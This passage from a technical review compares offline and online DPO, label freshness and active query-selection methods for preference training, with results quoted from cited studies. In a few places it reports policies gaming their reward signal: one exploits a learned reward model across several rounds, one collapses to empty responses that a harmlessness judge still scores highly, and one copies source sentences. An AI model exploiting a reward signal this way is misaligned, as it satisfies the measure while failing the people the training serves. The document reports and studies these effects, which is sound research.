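The chat runs give a cleaner comparison of offline and online training because they kept the reference policy fixed. In the mathematics runs, the reference was fixed for offline DPO but was updated with the generator in the other DPO runs, so some of their gain over offline DPO may come from updating the reference. Without those updates, the online run's responses could collapse to very short ones.

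### Why old samples destabilise reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning methods correct for stale responses with an *importance weight*, $w=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)$, which compares the current policy's probability for a response with that of the policy that wrote it. Small changes multiply over a long response. If each of 200 words becomes 2% more likely, the weight is about 52. In a batch of 64 where the other weights are all 1, that response dominates the update. The *effective sample size*,

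$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

falls from 64 to about 5.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Its method, which among other changes lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, stayed stable with responses 128 steps old. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses a weight that doesn't depend on the current policy, and reports stable training with 24 updates on the same batch. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method that reuses earlier samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

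How old the samples can be therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. DPO uses no importance weights, which may be another reason it tolerates old samples well. Most of this work concerns tasks where a program can check the answer, though *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also tests its method for learning from old samples on preference tuning. An answer checker doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so a tolerance of 128 steps on mathematics doesn't indicate how long a reward model trained on human preferences stays useful.

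### How long the labels last

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, varied the label age using human labellers, who picked the best of four responses from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Both arms trained with PPO, so both had fresh samples. In the offline arm, people judged only the starting model's responses. In the online arm, labelling continued during training, and before the policy wrote its $n$th response the project needed

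$$l(n)=N_r^0+(N_r-N_r^0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

labels. Here $N_r^0$ is the initial number of labels, $N_r$ is the total, and $N_\pi$ is 2 million responses. The schedule is front-loaded, with three quarters of the later labels due by the midpoint of training. After training the first reward model, they retrained it 19 times at evenly spaced label counts, starting afresh on all the labels so far.

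| Task | Labels in each arm | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The introduction to the paper gives a larger figure, 71%, for the Reddit task.

On the style tasks, training on 20,000 labels was no better than training on 5,000, so new labels could add little. The experimenters also held the policy to a KL divergence of 10 for cheerfulness and 6 for vividness. This fits Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples matter less when the policy doesn't have to move far.

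The summarisation result is less certain than the margins make it look. In the same evaluation, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts. Differences between training runs could be nearly as large as the online advantage, although that advantage did appear on both datasets. The online models also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the labellers from the same company who judged the results may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

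Continuous labelling was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and the reward model might already have trained on a careless labeller's work before anyone noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches instead: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated that schedule over four rounds, with eight random seeds for most settings. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to judge the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a much smaller reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, usually restarting it from the supervised model.

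One arm of the experiment trained its reward model on only the newest labels, so the amount of training data never grew. In the first round, the policy's true score dropped below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive. Renewing the labels was therefore enough to prevent the collapse. The KL penalty was very weak, which probably made the collapse worse than it would be in a production run. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds.

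New labels did not correct a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead of restarting, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

### Mixing old and new data

Old labels still have some value after new ones arrive. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best, but this could be because it used four times as much data as training on the newest labels alone. In a fairer comparison, a sample from all the rounds, limited to the size of one round, still slightly beat the newest labels. Restarting the policy may be part of the reason, because each new run begins by producing responses like those from the first round, which the old labels cover.

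For DPO, the recent evidence mostly concerns mixing the policy's own responses with other models'. *AIR* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter supervised model and gave every arm four pairs per prompt, with the same distribution of score gaps. One arm paired one of the model's own responses with each of four external ones. It beat using only external responses by 1.38 points and using only the model's own by 2.56. This resembles Tang and colleagues' finding that at least one response in a pair should be close to the starting policy. But the external responses also add variety, so the advantage isn't due to age alone.

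The best mixture probably depends on the model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that Mistral-Base performed better when trained on responses from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did worse with off-policy data.

In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a different way to update an archive. They paraphrase the old responses to resemble the current policy's writing while keeping them as correct as before. This reduces the mismatch with the policy without collecting new labels, but it can't show what people think of mistakes the policy has only recently started to make.

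### Weekly and monthly collection

A week of training can include thousands of updates, far more than the lags of up to 100 updates that worked in these preference experiments. A team that trains DPO directly on human labels collected weekly could therefore be using very old samples by the end of the week. If it instead trains a reward model on those labels, the policy can generate new responses every few updates for the reward model to score, and only the labels grow old. Noukhovitch and colleagues compare their larger values of $N$ to the batched labelling behind Llama 3.1, but they keep the reward model fixed, so the comparison covers only sample age.

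The age of the responses matters less than how far the policy has moved since they were collected. Labels don't become outdated while the policy is unchanged, and a month may be acceptable for a small change of style. For a larger change, the team could periodically judge a few hundred current responses and compare those judgements with the reward model's. A fall in agreement, like the one Tang and colleagues measured, would be a better reason to start a new collection than the number of days since the last one.

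None of these experiments shows how often it is best to collect new human labels. Ziegler and colleagues compared one reward model with a succession of 20 and tested nothing in between. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that three or four rounds may give much of the benefit, but they come from simulated labellers and a very small policy. Google DeepMind's periodic method, which renews its labels every 400 batches, also uses simulated labels. A direct test would collect the same total number of human comparisons in every arm, spread over, say, one, four or 20 rounds.

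## Choosing queries from a fixed pool of responses

Collecting labels over many rounds requires a model that keeps writing responses and people who keep judging them. A team that has only an archive of old responses can still choose which archived pairs to label. This is the cell of the two-by-two design with old responses and active selection. The usual procedure is called *pool-based selection*:

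1. Label a small random batch of pairs from the pool and train a reward model on them, often an ensemble.
2. Score every remaining pair with the acquisition function.
3. Label the pairs with the highest scores and retrain on all the labels so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label budget runs out.

No policy generates new responses during this procedure, so the procedure and the random baseline select queries from the same pool throughout. This makes the effect of selection easier to measure than when responses come from the current policy.

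Fixed pools are also convenient for research because experimenters can take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the queries that a selection rule picks. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) contrasts this synthetic setting with real use, in which the policy generates the candidates.

### Simulated mazes and robots

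Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested pool-based selection on simulated control tasks. The pool was recorded behaviour cut into short segments, and in place of a labeller, a program always chose the segment with the higher true reward. After selection, they scored the recordings with the learned reward model and trained a policy on them, without collecting new behaviour. Their results therefore measure the quality of the final policy.

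Their main rule used an ensemble of reward models that started from different random weights. If a share $p$ of the models predicts that the first segment wins, the pair's score is $p(1-p)$. This looks like the information factor from the theory, but here $p$ describes the models' predictions rather than the labeller's choices. With seven models, a 4–3 split scores 0.245, a 6–1 split scores 0.122 and a unanimous prediction scores 0. They also tried dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it for each prediction.

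Shin and colleagues found that on many standard benchmarks, they could still train a good policy after replacing every reward with zero or a constant. Such benchmarks can't be used to compare reward models, so the researchers focused on five tasks where the reward mattered. In the table, a policy trained with the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
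|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running cheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five tasks. (The paper's discussion puts this at all five, but the traffic result contradicts that.) Dropout disagreement used the same acquisition function but beat random queries only on the small maze. A poor estimate of uncertainty can evidently make active selection worse than random selection.

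The size of the advantage is less certain, because each score averages only three runs. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which gives the best and worst runs less weight. By that measure, the advantage of ensemble disagreement shrinks from 15 points to 7 on the small maze, from 15 to 1 on the medium maze and from 18 to 2 on the cheetah task. On the kitchen task it grows from 25 to 63. The ranking stays the same on these four tasks, but a few unusual runs account for much of the gap.

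The advantage also depended on when selection began. On the cheetah task, Shin and colleagues varied how many random labels they collected first. With 50 initial labels, disagreement scored 41.6 and random queries 34.2 (on a different scale from the table). Disagreement still scored higher with 25 or 100, but by less. They suggest that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements are informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

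With 50 initial labels and five new ones per round, selecting queries by disagreement scored 31.1 against 10.0. With ten new labels per round, the gap fell to 7.4 points. Active selection seems to help most when labels are scarce but the first reward model is already good enough to identify the queries it handles poorly.

### When people provide the labels

A simulated labeller never makes mistakes, so these results may be too favourable to active selection. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform for similar control tasks and hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They gave the workers examples with explanations and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a set checked by experts. In a test on a driving task, these steps brought agreement with experts to 98%.

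The crowdworkers' labels were about as useful as simulated ones. With one of the training methods, the average score on nine locomotion tasks was 73.3 with crowdworkers' labels and 73.7 with simulated labels. On three driving tasks, policies trained on crowdworkers' labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for simulated labels. So pool-based selection can still work with human labels, but these averages don't show how accurately people label the particular pairs on which an ensemble's members disagree.

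The platform offers random sampling, ensemble disagreement, custom rules and a "schedule" sampler. Yuan and colleagues treat random sampling as the standard baseline and cite earlier work in which it was competitive with active selection in many environments.

The schedule sampler makes it harder to separate freshness from selection, because during online training it favours segments that resemble the current policy's behaviour. If a pool contains responses of different ages, an acquisition function could improve the result simply by picking the newest ones. This would look like a selection effect, although a random draw from only the recent responses might do just as well.

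### Duplicate queries in a pool of Reddit summaries

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed pool-based test for language models. The pool had 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries, and people had already judged these pairs for an earlier project. The pairs covered only about 14,000 posts, so each post appeared in six or seven pairs on average. After each round of 320 new labels, the experimenters retrained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model.

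They first tried a standard measure of disagreement, known as BALD:

$$U=H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$th network's probability that the first summary wins and $H$ is entropy. The score is high when the networks are individually confident but disagree with one another, and zero when they all predict 50%.

BALD was no better than random selection on the Reddit test set because its batches repeated the same posts. If the ensemble is uncertain about one pair, it is usually uncertain about other pairs for the same post. One label might settle most of that uncertainty, but the scores don't change until the whole batch of 320 has been labelled and the networks retrained. Some posts appeared more than ten times in BALD's first batch, and throughout training only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct.

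Retraining after every label would fix this, but it would be slow and would leave annotators waiting. Melo and colleagues instead added a term that favours posts unlike those already chosen. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the pair with the largest value of

$$U+\beta\left[\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right].$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from post $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the language model's internal representation, so it is larger for unusual posts. $n(x)$ is the number of chosen posts within $D(x)/2$ of $x$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the diversity term and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

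With BAL-PM's settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $d=1$, choosing one nearby post lowers a candidate's score by 0.01. A second lowers it by another 0.005 and a third by about 0.003. The counts change after every pick, without new labels or retraining, so a batch can no longer fill up with copies of one uncertain case. Nearly all of BAL-PM's batches contained 320 different posts until it began to run out of new ones.

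BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on the Reddit test set. On a separate set of news summaries, which the pool didn't cover, it needed 68% fewer. BALD also beat random selection on the news summaries, but by less than BAL-PM once there was more data. The larger gain on unfamiliar text is consistent with the idea that selection helps mainly by finding rare cases that random sampling misses, as in Das and colleagues' theoretical example.

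Removing either the diversity term or BALD's score made performance worse. Replacing BALD's score with the prediction's total uncertainty, which also counts random disagreement among people, made it much worse. The saving was about the same (31–33%) with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and BALD alone still gained nothing.

With only 24,000 labels, about a quarter of the pool, BAL-PM also matched a model trained on all of it. Selection explains only part of this reduction, because much of the pool was redundant whichever selection rule was used. If the 33% saving held at that level, random selection would have needed about 36,000 labels, still well under half the pool.

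The percentages also leave out the labels used for validation. Melo and colleagues used 33,083 labelled pairs to decide when to stop training, more than the 24,000 on which they trained. Both arms used these validation labels, so the comparison is fair, but a team starting without any labels would need to collect some for validation as well, and its overall saving would be smaller.

### Building diversity into the score

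Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a score that accounts for redundancy without a separate diversity term. They treat the policy as linear in the features of its last layer and choose pairs that increase the determinant of the information matrix $H$, an approach called D-optimal design. The gain from adding a pair with feature difference $z$ is

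$$\log\det(H+vv^\top)-\log\det H=\log\big(1+v^\top H^{-1}v\big),\qquad v=\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,z.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the pool contains two identical pairs, A and A′, and an unrelated pair B. All three look like even contests, so $p(1-p)=0.25$. The uncertainty $z^\top H^{-1}z$ is 8 for A and A′ and 4 for B. Individually, A and A′ each offer a gain of $\log 3=1.10$ and B offers $\log 2=0.69$, so a rule that takes the top two at once would choose A and A′. But adding A to $H$ lowers the uncertainty about A′ to 2.67 and its gain to 0.51, which makes B the better second choice. The total gain is 1.79 for A and B, compared with 1.61 for A and A′.

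The difference grows with batch size. Ten copies of A would give a total of 3.04, while ten unrelated pairs like B would give 6.93. Updating the matrix requires only the features of each chosen pair and the current estimate of $p$, so the algorithm can do it before anyone provides a label.

Kveton and colleagues test two versions. ADPO starts with no labels and collects them as it goes, retraining only occasionally. ADPO+ starts with labels for the entire pool and uses them to choose which pairs to train on, so it can reduce computation but not labelling.

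In a simulation based on image features, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 training pairs to match the largest prediction error of random selection with 32,768 pairs. This doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because ADPO+ had already seen every label. ADPO was never worse than random selection on the same measure, and with more labels it beat the other methods for choosing which pairs to label on all three measures.

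The language-model results are weaker. The pool had 5,000 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with two existing responses, and the policies were Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-3. The competing rules included Muldrew and colleagues' preference for large reward gaps and a version of Das and colleagues' APO that ignores the $p(1-p)$ factor. ADPO+ was clearly the best at widening the implicit reward gap between preferred and rejected responses and at predicting the labels with the right confidence. ADPO was only among the best three of the five methods when the budget was large. The methods differed least clearly in accuracy, perhaps because many of the paired responses were similar in quality. Kveton and colleagues do not report how many labels ADPO saves on language models.

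A pool of 5,000 is also small for comparing selection rules. With 4,096 labels, one of the larger budgets plotted, each rule has selected 82% of the pool and any two rules must share at least 78% of their selections, so the choice of rule can make little difference.

### Better predictions and better responses

Both language-model studies tested how well a model predicts preferences between given responses, not what the trained policy writes. Melo and colleagues measured how well a separate preference model predicted unseen human judgements. Kveton and colleagues measured how well the policy's implicit reward ranked the pairs in the pool, many of which the policy had trained on.

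Melo and colleagues argue that better prediction should lead to better policies. They support this with a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Using the preference model to pick the best of several responses produced a higher win rate as the model's predictions improved. They deliberately omit most of the difficulties of training a language model from the simulation and leave the full test to future work.

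The argument is harder to make for implicit rewards. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked the original pairs more accurately than online policies but generated worse responses. A selection rule that improves accuracy on the pool could therefore fail to improve the policy.

A separate reward model is a safer measure, but it still becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from the pool, even with carefully chosen old pairs.

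### Does a mixed old pool leave more for selection to do?

Selection should gain more from an old, mixed pool than from current responses. An archive can contain repeated prompts, lopsided pairs from strong and weak models, and topics on which the reward model is already accurate. Random selection uses labels on all of these. A current policy's own responses tend to include fewer lopsided pairs. Kveton and colleagues also note that random selection tends to be competitive when the candidates already cover the feature space evenly.

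But fresh responses can be redundant too. A policy that writes 16 responses to one prompt may produce 16 versions of the same answer, so a diversity term could be just as useful for choosing among them. An old pool may also lack the comparisons needed to improve the policy.

Shin and colleagues' results allow a rough check. For two simulated robots, they used one pool recorded from a single partly trained policy and another recorded from successive policies produced during training.

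| Robot | Pool recorded from | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | One policy | 102.2 | 103.0 |
| Cheetah | A succession of policies | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Hopper | One policy | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Hopper | A succession of policies | 97.8 | 98.4 |

The mixed pool helped selection slightly more for the cheetah and slightly less for the hopper. However, a constant reward worked nearly as well as the true one, or better, on these tasks, so even a large improvement in the reward model might not show up in the policy's score.

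The other studies can't settle the question either. The 33% saving on Reddit summaries was for predicting human judgements, while the gains in the mazes were in a policy's score. Neither experiment applied the same rule to responses from a current policy, so a larger gain in one of these pools could be due to the task, the measure or the number of duplicates as easily as to the age of the data.

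## Choosing queries among the current model's responses

Researchers can also measure the effect of selection on fresh responses by comparing active with random selection when each arm draws its candidates from its own current policy. These comparisons have produced conflicting results. Several groups report that active selection reached a given win rate with far fewer labels, but Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of task, policy and judge and found that random selection did better in most of them.

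### Prompt entropy, then reward margin

Muldrew and colleagues tested their two-stage rule on two tasks. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model had to finish film reviews on a positive note, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model had to summarise Reddit posts. For the summaries, each round had four steps:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random, sample eight responses to each to estimate its entropy, and keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
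2. Have the current policy write two responses to each remaining prompt, and calculate the margin, which is the gap between their implicit rewards.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the widest margins to the labeller.
4. Return the policy to its starting weights and train it on all the labels so far.

The random arm skipped the scoring. GPT-4 provided the labels and also judged the results, comparing reviews with the starting model's and summaries with human-written ones. These are average win rates over nine runs:

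| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are mostly about 1 point, so the larger gains are unlikely to be noise. On film reviews, the two-stage rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, so it needed about a third fewer labels. Most of the benefit came from the margin, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using it alone because it is simpler. No rule stood out after the first 128 labels, as one would expect of the margin, because every implicit reward is zero before training begins.

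Their argument for wide margins rests on how DPO weights its updates. If a pair has margin $m$, its update has weight $\sigma(-m)$ when the label matches the policy's prediction and $\sigma(m)$ when the label contradicts it. At $m=3$ these weights are 0.05 and 0.95, while a tied pair always has weight 0.5. A confident mistake therefore produces a large correction, and the margin rule picked out many of them.

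It also picks out pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and these teach it almost nothing. If the policy is right on a share $a$ of the selected pairs, the average weight is

$$a\,\sigma(-m)+(1-a)\,\sigma(m).$$

When the policy is right half the time, the expected weight is 0.5 at any margin, the same as for a tie. It falls as the policy improves, reaching 0.09 at $m=3$ and 95% accuracy. Larger weights therefore can't explain the gains unless the policy ranks the selected pairs worse than chance. The gains more likely arise because responses with very different implicit rewards also differ more in content, which makes each comparison more informative. Under either explanation, wide margins should become less useful as the policy learns what the labeller prefers.

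### A broader test with newer models

Oh and colleagues applied the same two-stage rule to four newer policies, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested harmlessness and helpfulness on prompts from Anthropic's public data, and general instructions on prompts from UltraFeedback. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, and each run took 625 steps of online DPO with 64 pairs per step.

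The judges ranged widely in quality. DeBERTa is a small, weak reward model, Skywork a strong one, and Beaver one trained for safety. Three models of the GPT-5 family also served as judges. In each run, the judge that provided the labels also computed the win rate against the policy's starting point, so 50% means no improvement. The table shows some of the contrasts, with standard deviations across the three runs:

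| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |

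Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six that used a GPT-5-family judge, where it led by 3 to 19 points. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, active selection finished between 49% and 52%, so training had achieved almost nothing, while random selection finished between 53% and 58%. Oh and colleagues call the benefit of active selection negligible, but with these judges it did clearly worse than random selection.

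The large spread in the Gemma-2B result comes from runs that collapsed. Oh and colleagues also measured each policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. One run that lost 28 points and two that lost nothing would give nearly the same figures. Active selection left accuracy unchanged (+0.06 ± 0.36).

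Average accuracy collapsed, falling by more than 9 points, in six combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. All three collapses under active selection were on general instructions, so it did not prevent collapse on every task. Active selection led by more than 3 points in only five combinations, and random selection had collapsed in all five, so these collapses account for most of active selection's apparent wins.

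Win rates can be meaningless in these cases. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70% because an empty response is harmless.

The low win rates and the avoided collapses might have a common cause. If the margin rule mostly selects pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, DPO changes the policy only slightly, so the policy gains less from a good judge and has less opportunity to exploit a bad one. The harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini fit this explanation because active selection had lower win rates but slightly higher benchmark accuracy for all three policies. A comparison at equal KL divergence would test the explanation, but Oh and colleagues don't report one.

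They offer a different explanation, that the current policy's responses are already so informative that choosing among them adds little. Their experiments can't confirm this because they tested only one acquisition rule. They acknowledge this limitation, along with the absence of models above 7 billion parameters.

### Narrow margins instead of wide ones

Selecting the *narrowest* margins has produced the opposite result, so the choice of rule matters a great deal. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through offline DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The model wrote eight responses to each new prompt, giving 28 possible pairs. PairRM, the small preference model, stood in for the human labeller.

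They tested the choice of pair and the choice of prompt separately. In one set of runs, they took the pair with the narrowest margin, the widest margin or a random pair from each prompt. In the other, they formed one random pair per prompt and ranked the pairs by margin across all prompts. Choosing narrow margins beat random selection in both cases, and choosing wide margins did worse than random. After training on the 15,000 pairs with the narrowest margins, adding the 5,000 with the widest even lowered the win rate.

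This may be because labels on narrow-margin pairs were more likely to correct the policy, which agreed with PairRM on about 54–55% of those pairs and 61–63% of the wide-margin ones. The policy still disagreed with PairRM on more than a third of the wide-margin pairs, so its implicit reward was often overconfident.

Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds of 5,000 labels each, with the policy writing new responses in every round. Selecting both pairs and prompts with narrow margins improved the win rate in all three rounds. With random selection, the win rate rose for the first round or two and then fell. Selection may therefore matter more in later rounds, once the policy has learned what is easy, although this was a single experiment with one labeller.

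They also tested how to divide the labels across three rounds, keeping the total number of prompts the same. With GPT-4 as judge, the model scored 13.5% on AlpacaEval 2 when the number of prompts decreased each round, 13.1% when it stayed the same and 12.1% when it increased. The test has 805 prompts, so the standard error of each score is around 1 point, and these differences are weak evidence for labelling early.

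Yang and colleagues' results may contradict those of Muldrew and colleagues because the experiments started from different models. Yang and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used very few labels and began with a model that had no preference training, a setting where large updates are most useful. Their own policy had already learned from thousands of comparisons, so it made more predictions that were both confident and correct.

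### Disagreement within an ensemble

A margin is one model's prediction, and it can't separate a pair that is truly close from a pair the model knows little about. An ensemble can. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, built a method called SEA around a set of small reward networks that share a frozen language model. For each prompt, SEA takes these steps:

1. The current policy writes a set of candidate responses.
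2. SEA picks one reward network at random and takes that network's favourite response. This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard way to try options that might plausibly be the best.
3. For the second response, it takes the one whose predicted result against the first varies most across the networks.
4. The labeller judges the pair, and both the policy and the reward networks learn from the answer.

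For a fixed share of the prompts, a randomly chosen reward network provides the label instead, at no labelling cost. Only the policy trains on these *synthetic labels*.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on Reddit summaries with Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using a reward model as the labeller. The baseline was online DPO on two ordinary samples from the current policy. SEA beat the baseline at every size, and also when both methods used IPO or SLiC instead of DPO. With DPO, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels to reach the same win rates.

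They also tested active selection without synthetic labels on the 1-billion-parameter policy. It beat the baseline, and adding synthetic labels raised the win rate further. Another version kept the policy fixed, trained only the reward networks, and used them to pick the best of several responses at test time. Its performance stopped improving once the reward networks had converged, because the fixed policy's responses limited it.

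SEA selects responses that are both good and informative, and the combination seems to matter. Liu and colleagues compared the policies trained with three ways of choosing the pair, and SEA's rule did best. Choosing the pair with the greatest disagreement, which resembles the rule in Google DeepMind's exploration work, came second. Choosing two responses that each looked like the best came last, probably because such pairs are too similar to be very informative.

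SEA's first response is the one that one of its reward networks scores highest among many, so its training pairs probably contain better responses than random pairs do. Some of its advantage over online DPO could come from that higher quality rather than from labels that are more informative about people's preferences. A control arm could test this by using the reward networks to choose one good response and drawing the other at random.

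### Disagreement measured with gradients

*ActiveDPO* avoids a separate reward model. It extends the uncertainty formula from the linear theory by replacing fixed features with gradients, which describe how each of the policy's weights would have to change to raise a response's implicit reward. The score for a pair is

$$\big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where the matrix $V$ records the gradient differences of the pairs already chosen. A pair scores highly if it would change the policy in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The algorithm updates $V$ after every pick, as Kveton and colleagues' does, to avoid near-copies within a batch.

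A full gradient is as large as the model, so the algorithm computes the gradient for only a small set of added weights and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because the magnitude depends on the length of the response and would otherwise influence the choice.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each selection rule picked 50 of the 3,000 pairs. *ActiveDPO* reports higher average rewards than random selection across the models and datasets. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results, using only 100 test prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper also reports that the rules tend to perform more alike on larger models. In one comparison, the gradient rule's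 lead had disappeared by the last round.

A side experiment suggests that no single dataset is best for every policy. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained each version on each of three preference datasets. The second dataset gave one version its highest win rate and the other its lowest. Choosing data without considering the policy would mean using the same dataset for both.

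### Sending only disputed prompts to the labeller

SEA decides at random which prompts get a real label. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, make that decision with the reward networks. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 reward networks votes for its favourite. If a share $\hat p_j$ of the networks votes for response $j$, the *vote entropy* is

$$\mathrm{VE}(x)=-\sum_j\hat p_j\log\hat p_j.$$

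A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0. A 17–3 split has an entropy of 0.42, close to the median in the data, and a 10–5–5 split has an entropy of 1.04. Prompts with high vote entropy go to the labeller, and the rest get synthetic labels.

AERO sets a new dividing line for each batch. It tries every possible line and keeps the one with the largest value of $w_0w_1(u_0-u_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts on either side and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. For five prompts scoring 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the line would fall between 0.1 and 0.7. Between 19% and 66% of the prompts in each batch were sent to the labeller.

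For those prompts, AERO picks a pair much as SEA does. For the others, it picks the pair whose winner the networks predict most confidently. It also drops near-even pairs, where the typical network gives each response a probability of winning roughly between 0.29 and 0.71. Yang and colleagues would label similar pairs first. But removing AERO's filter made only a small difference, so its results are not strong evidence against labelling near-even pairs.

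The largest policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Singhal and colleagues trained once with each method:

| Method | Labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 29.71% | 17.0% |
| Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.47% | 17.7% |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.36% | 15.8% |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.39% | 17.2% |

On AlpacaEval 2, AERO matched SEA with a third fewer labels and beat online DPO by 4 points with about half as many. AERO had no such advantage on Arena-Hard, where the error margins are between 1 and 2 points and no method clearly improved on the starting model. Each method was run only once, so the AlpacaEval gap could also be partly due to luck.

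The smaller policies were tested with more runs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, AERO averaged 15.3% over three seeds with 31,500 labels, and SEA averaged 14.2% with 45,300. A single run of online DPO scored 12.9% with 64,000 labels. On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO and SEA were too close to separate, at 11.7% and 11.5%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of selection, because AERO also trains on synthetic labels. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a control on the 1-billion-parameter policy that sent the same average share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random, with everything else unchanged. AERO's average win rate was higher than the control's at every shared label count. AERO also did better over the whole label range in all three pairs of runs.

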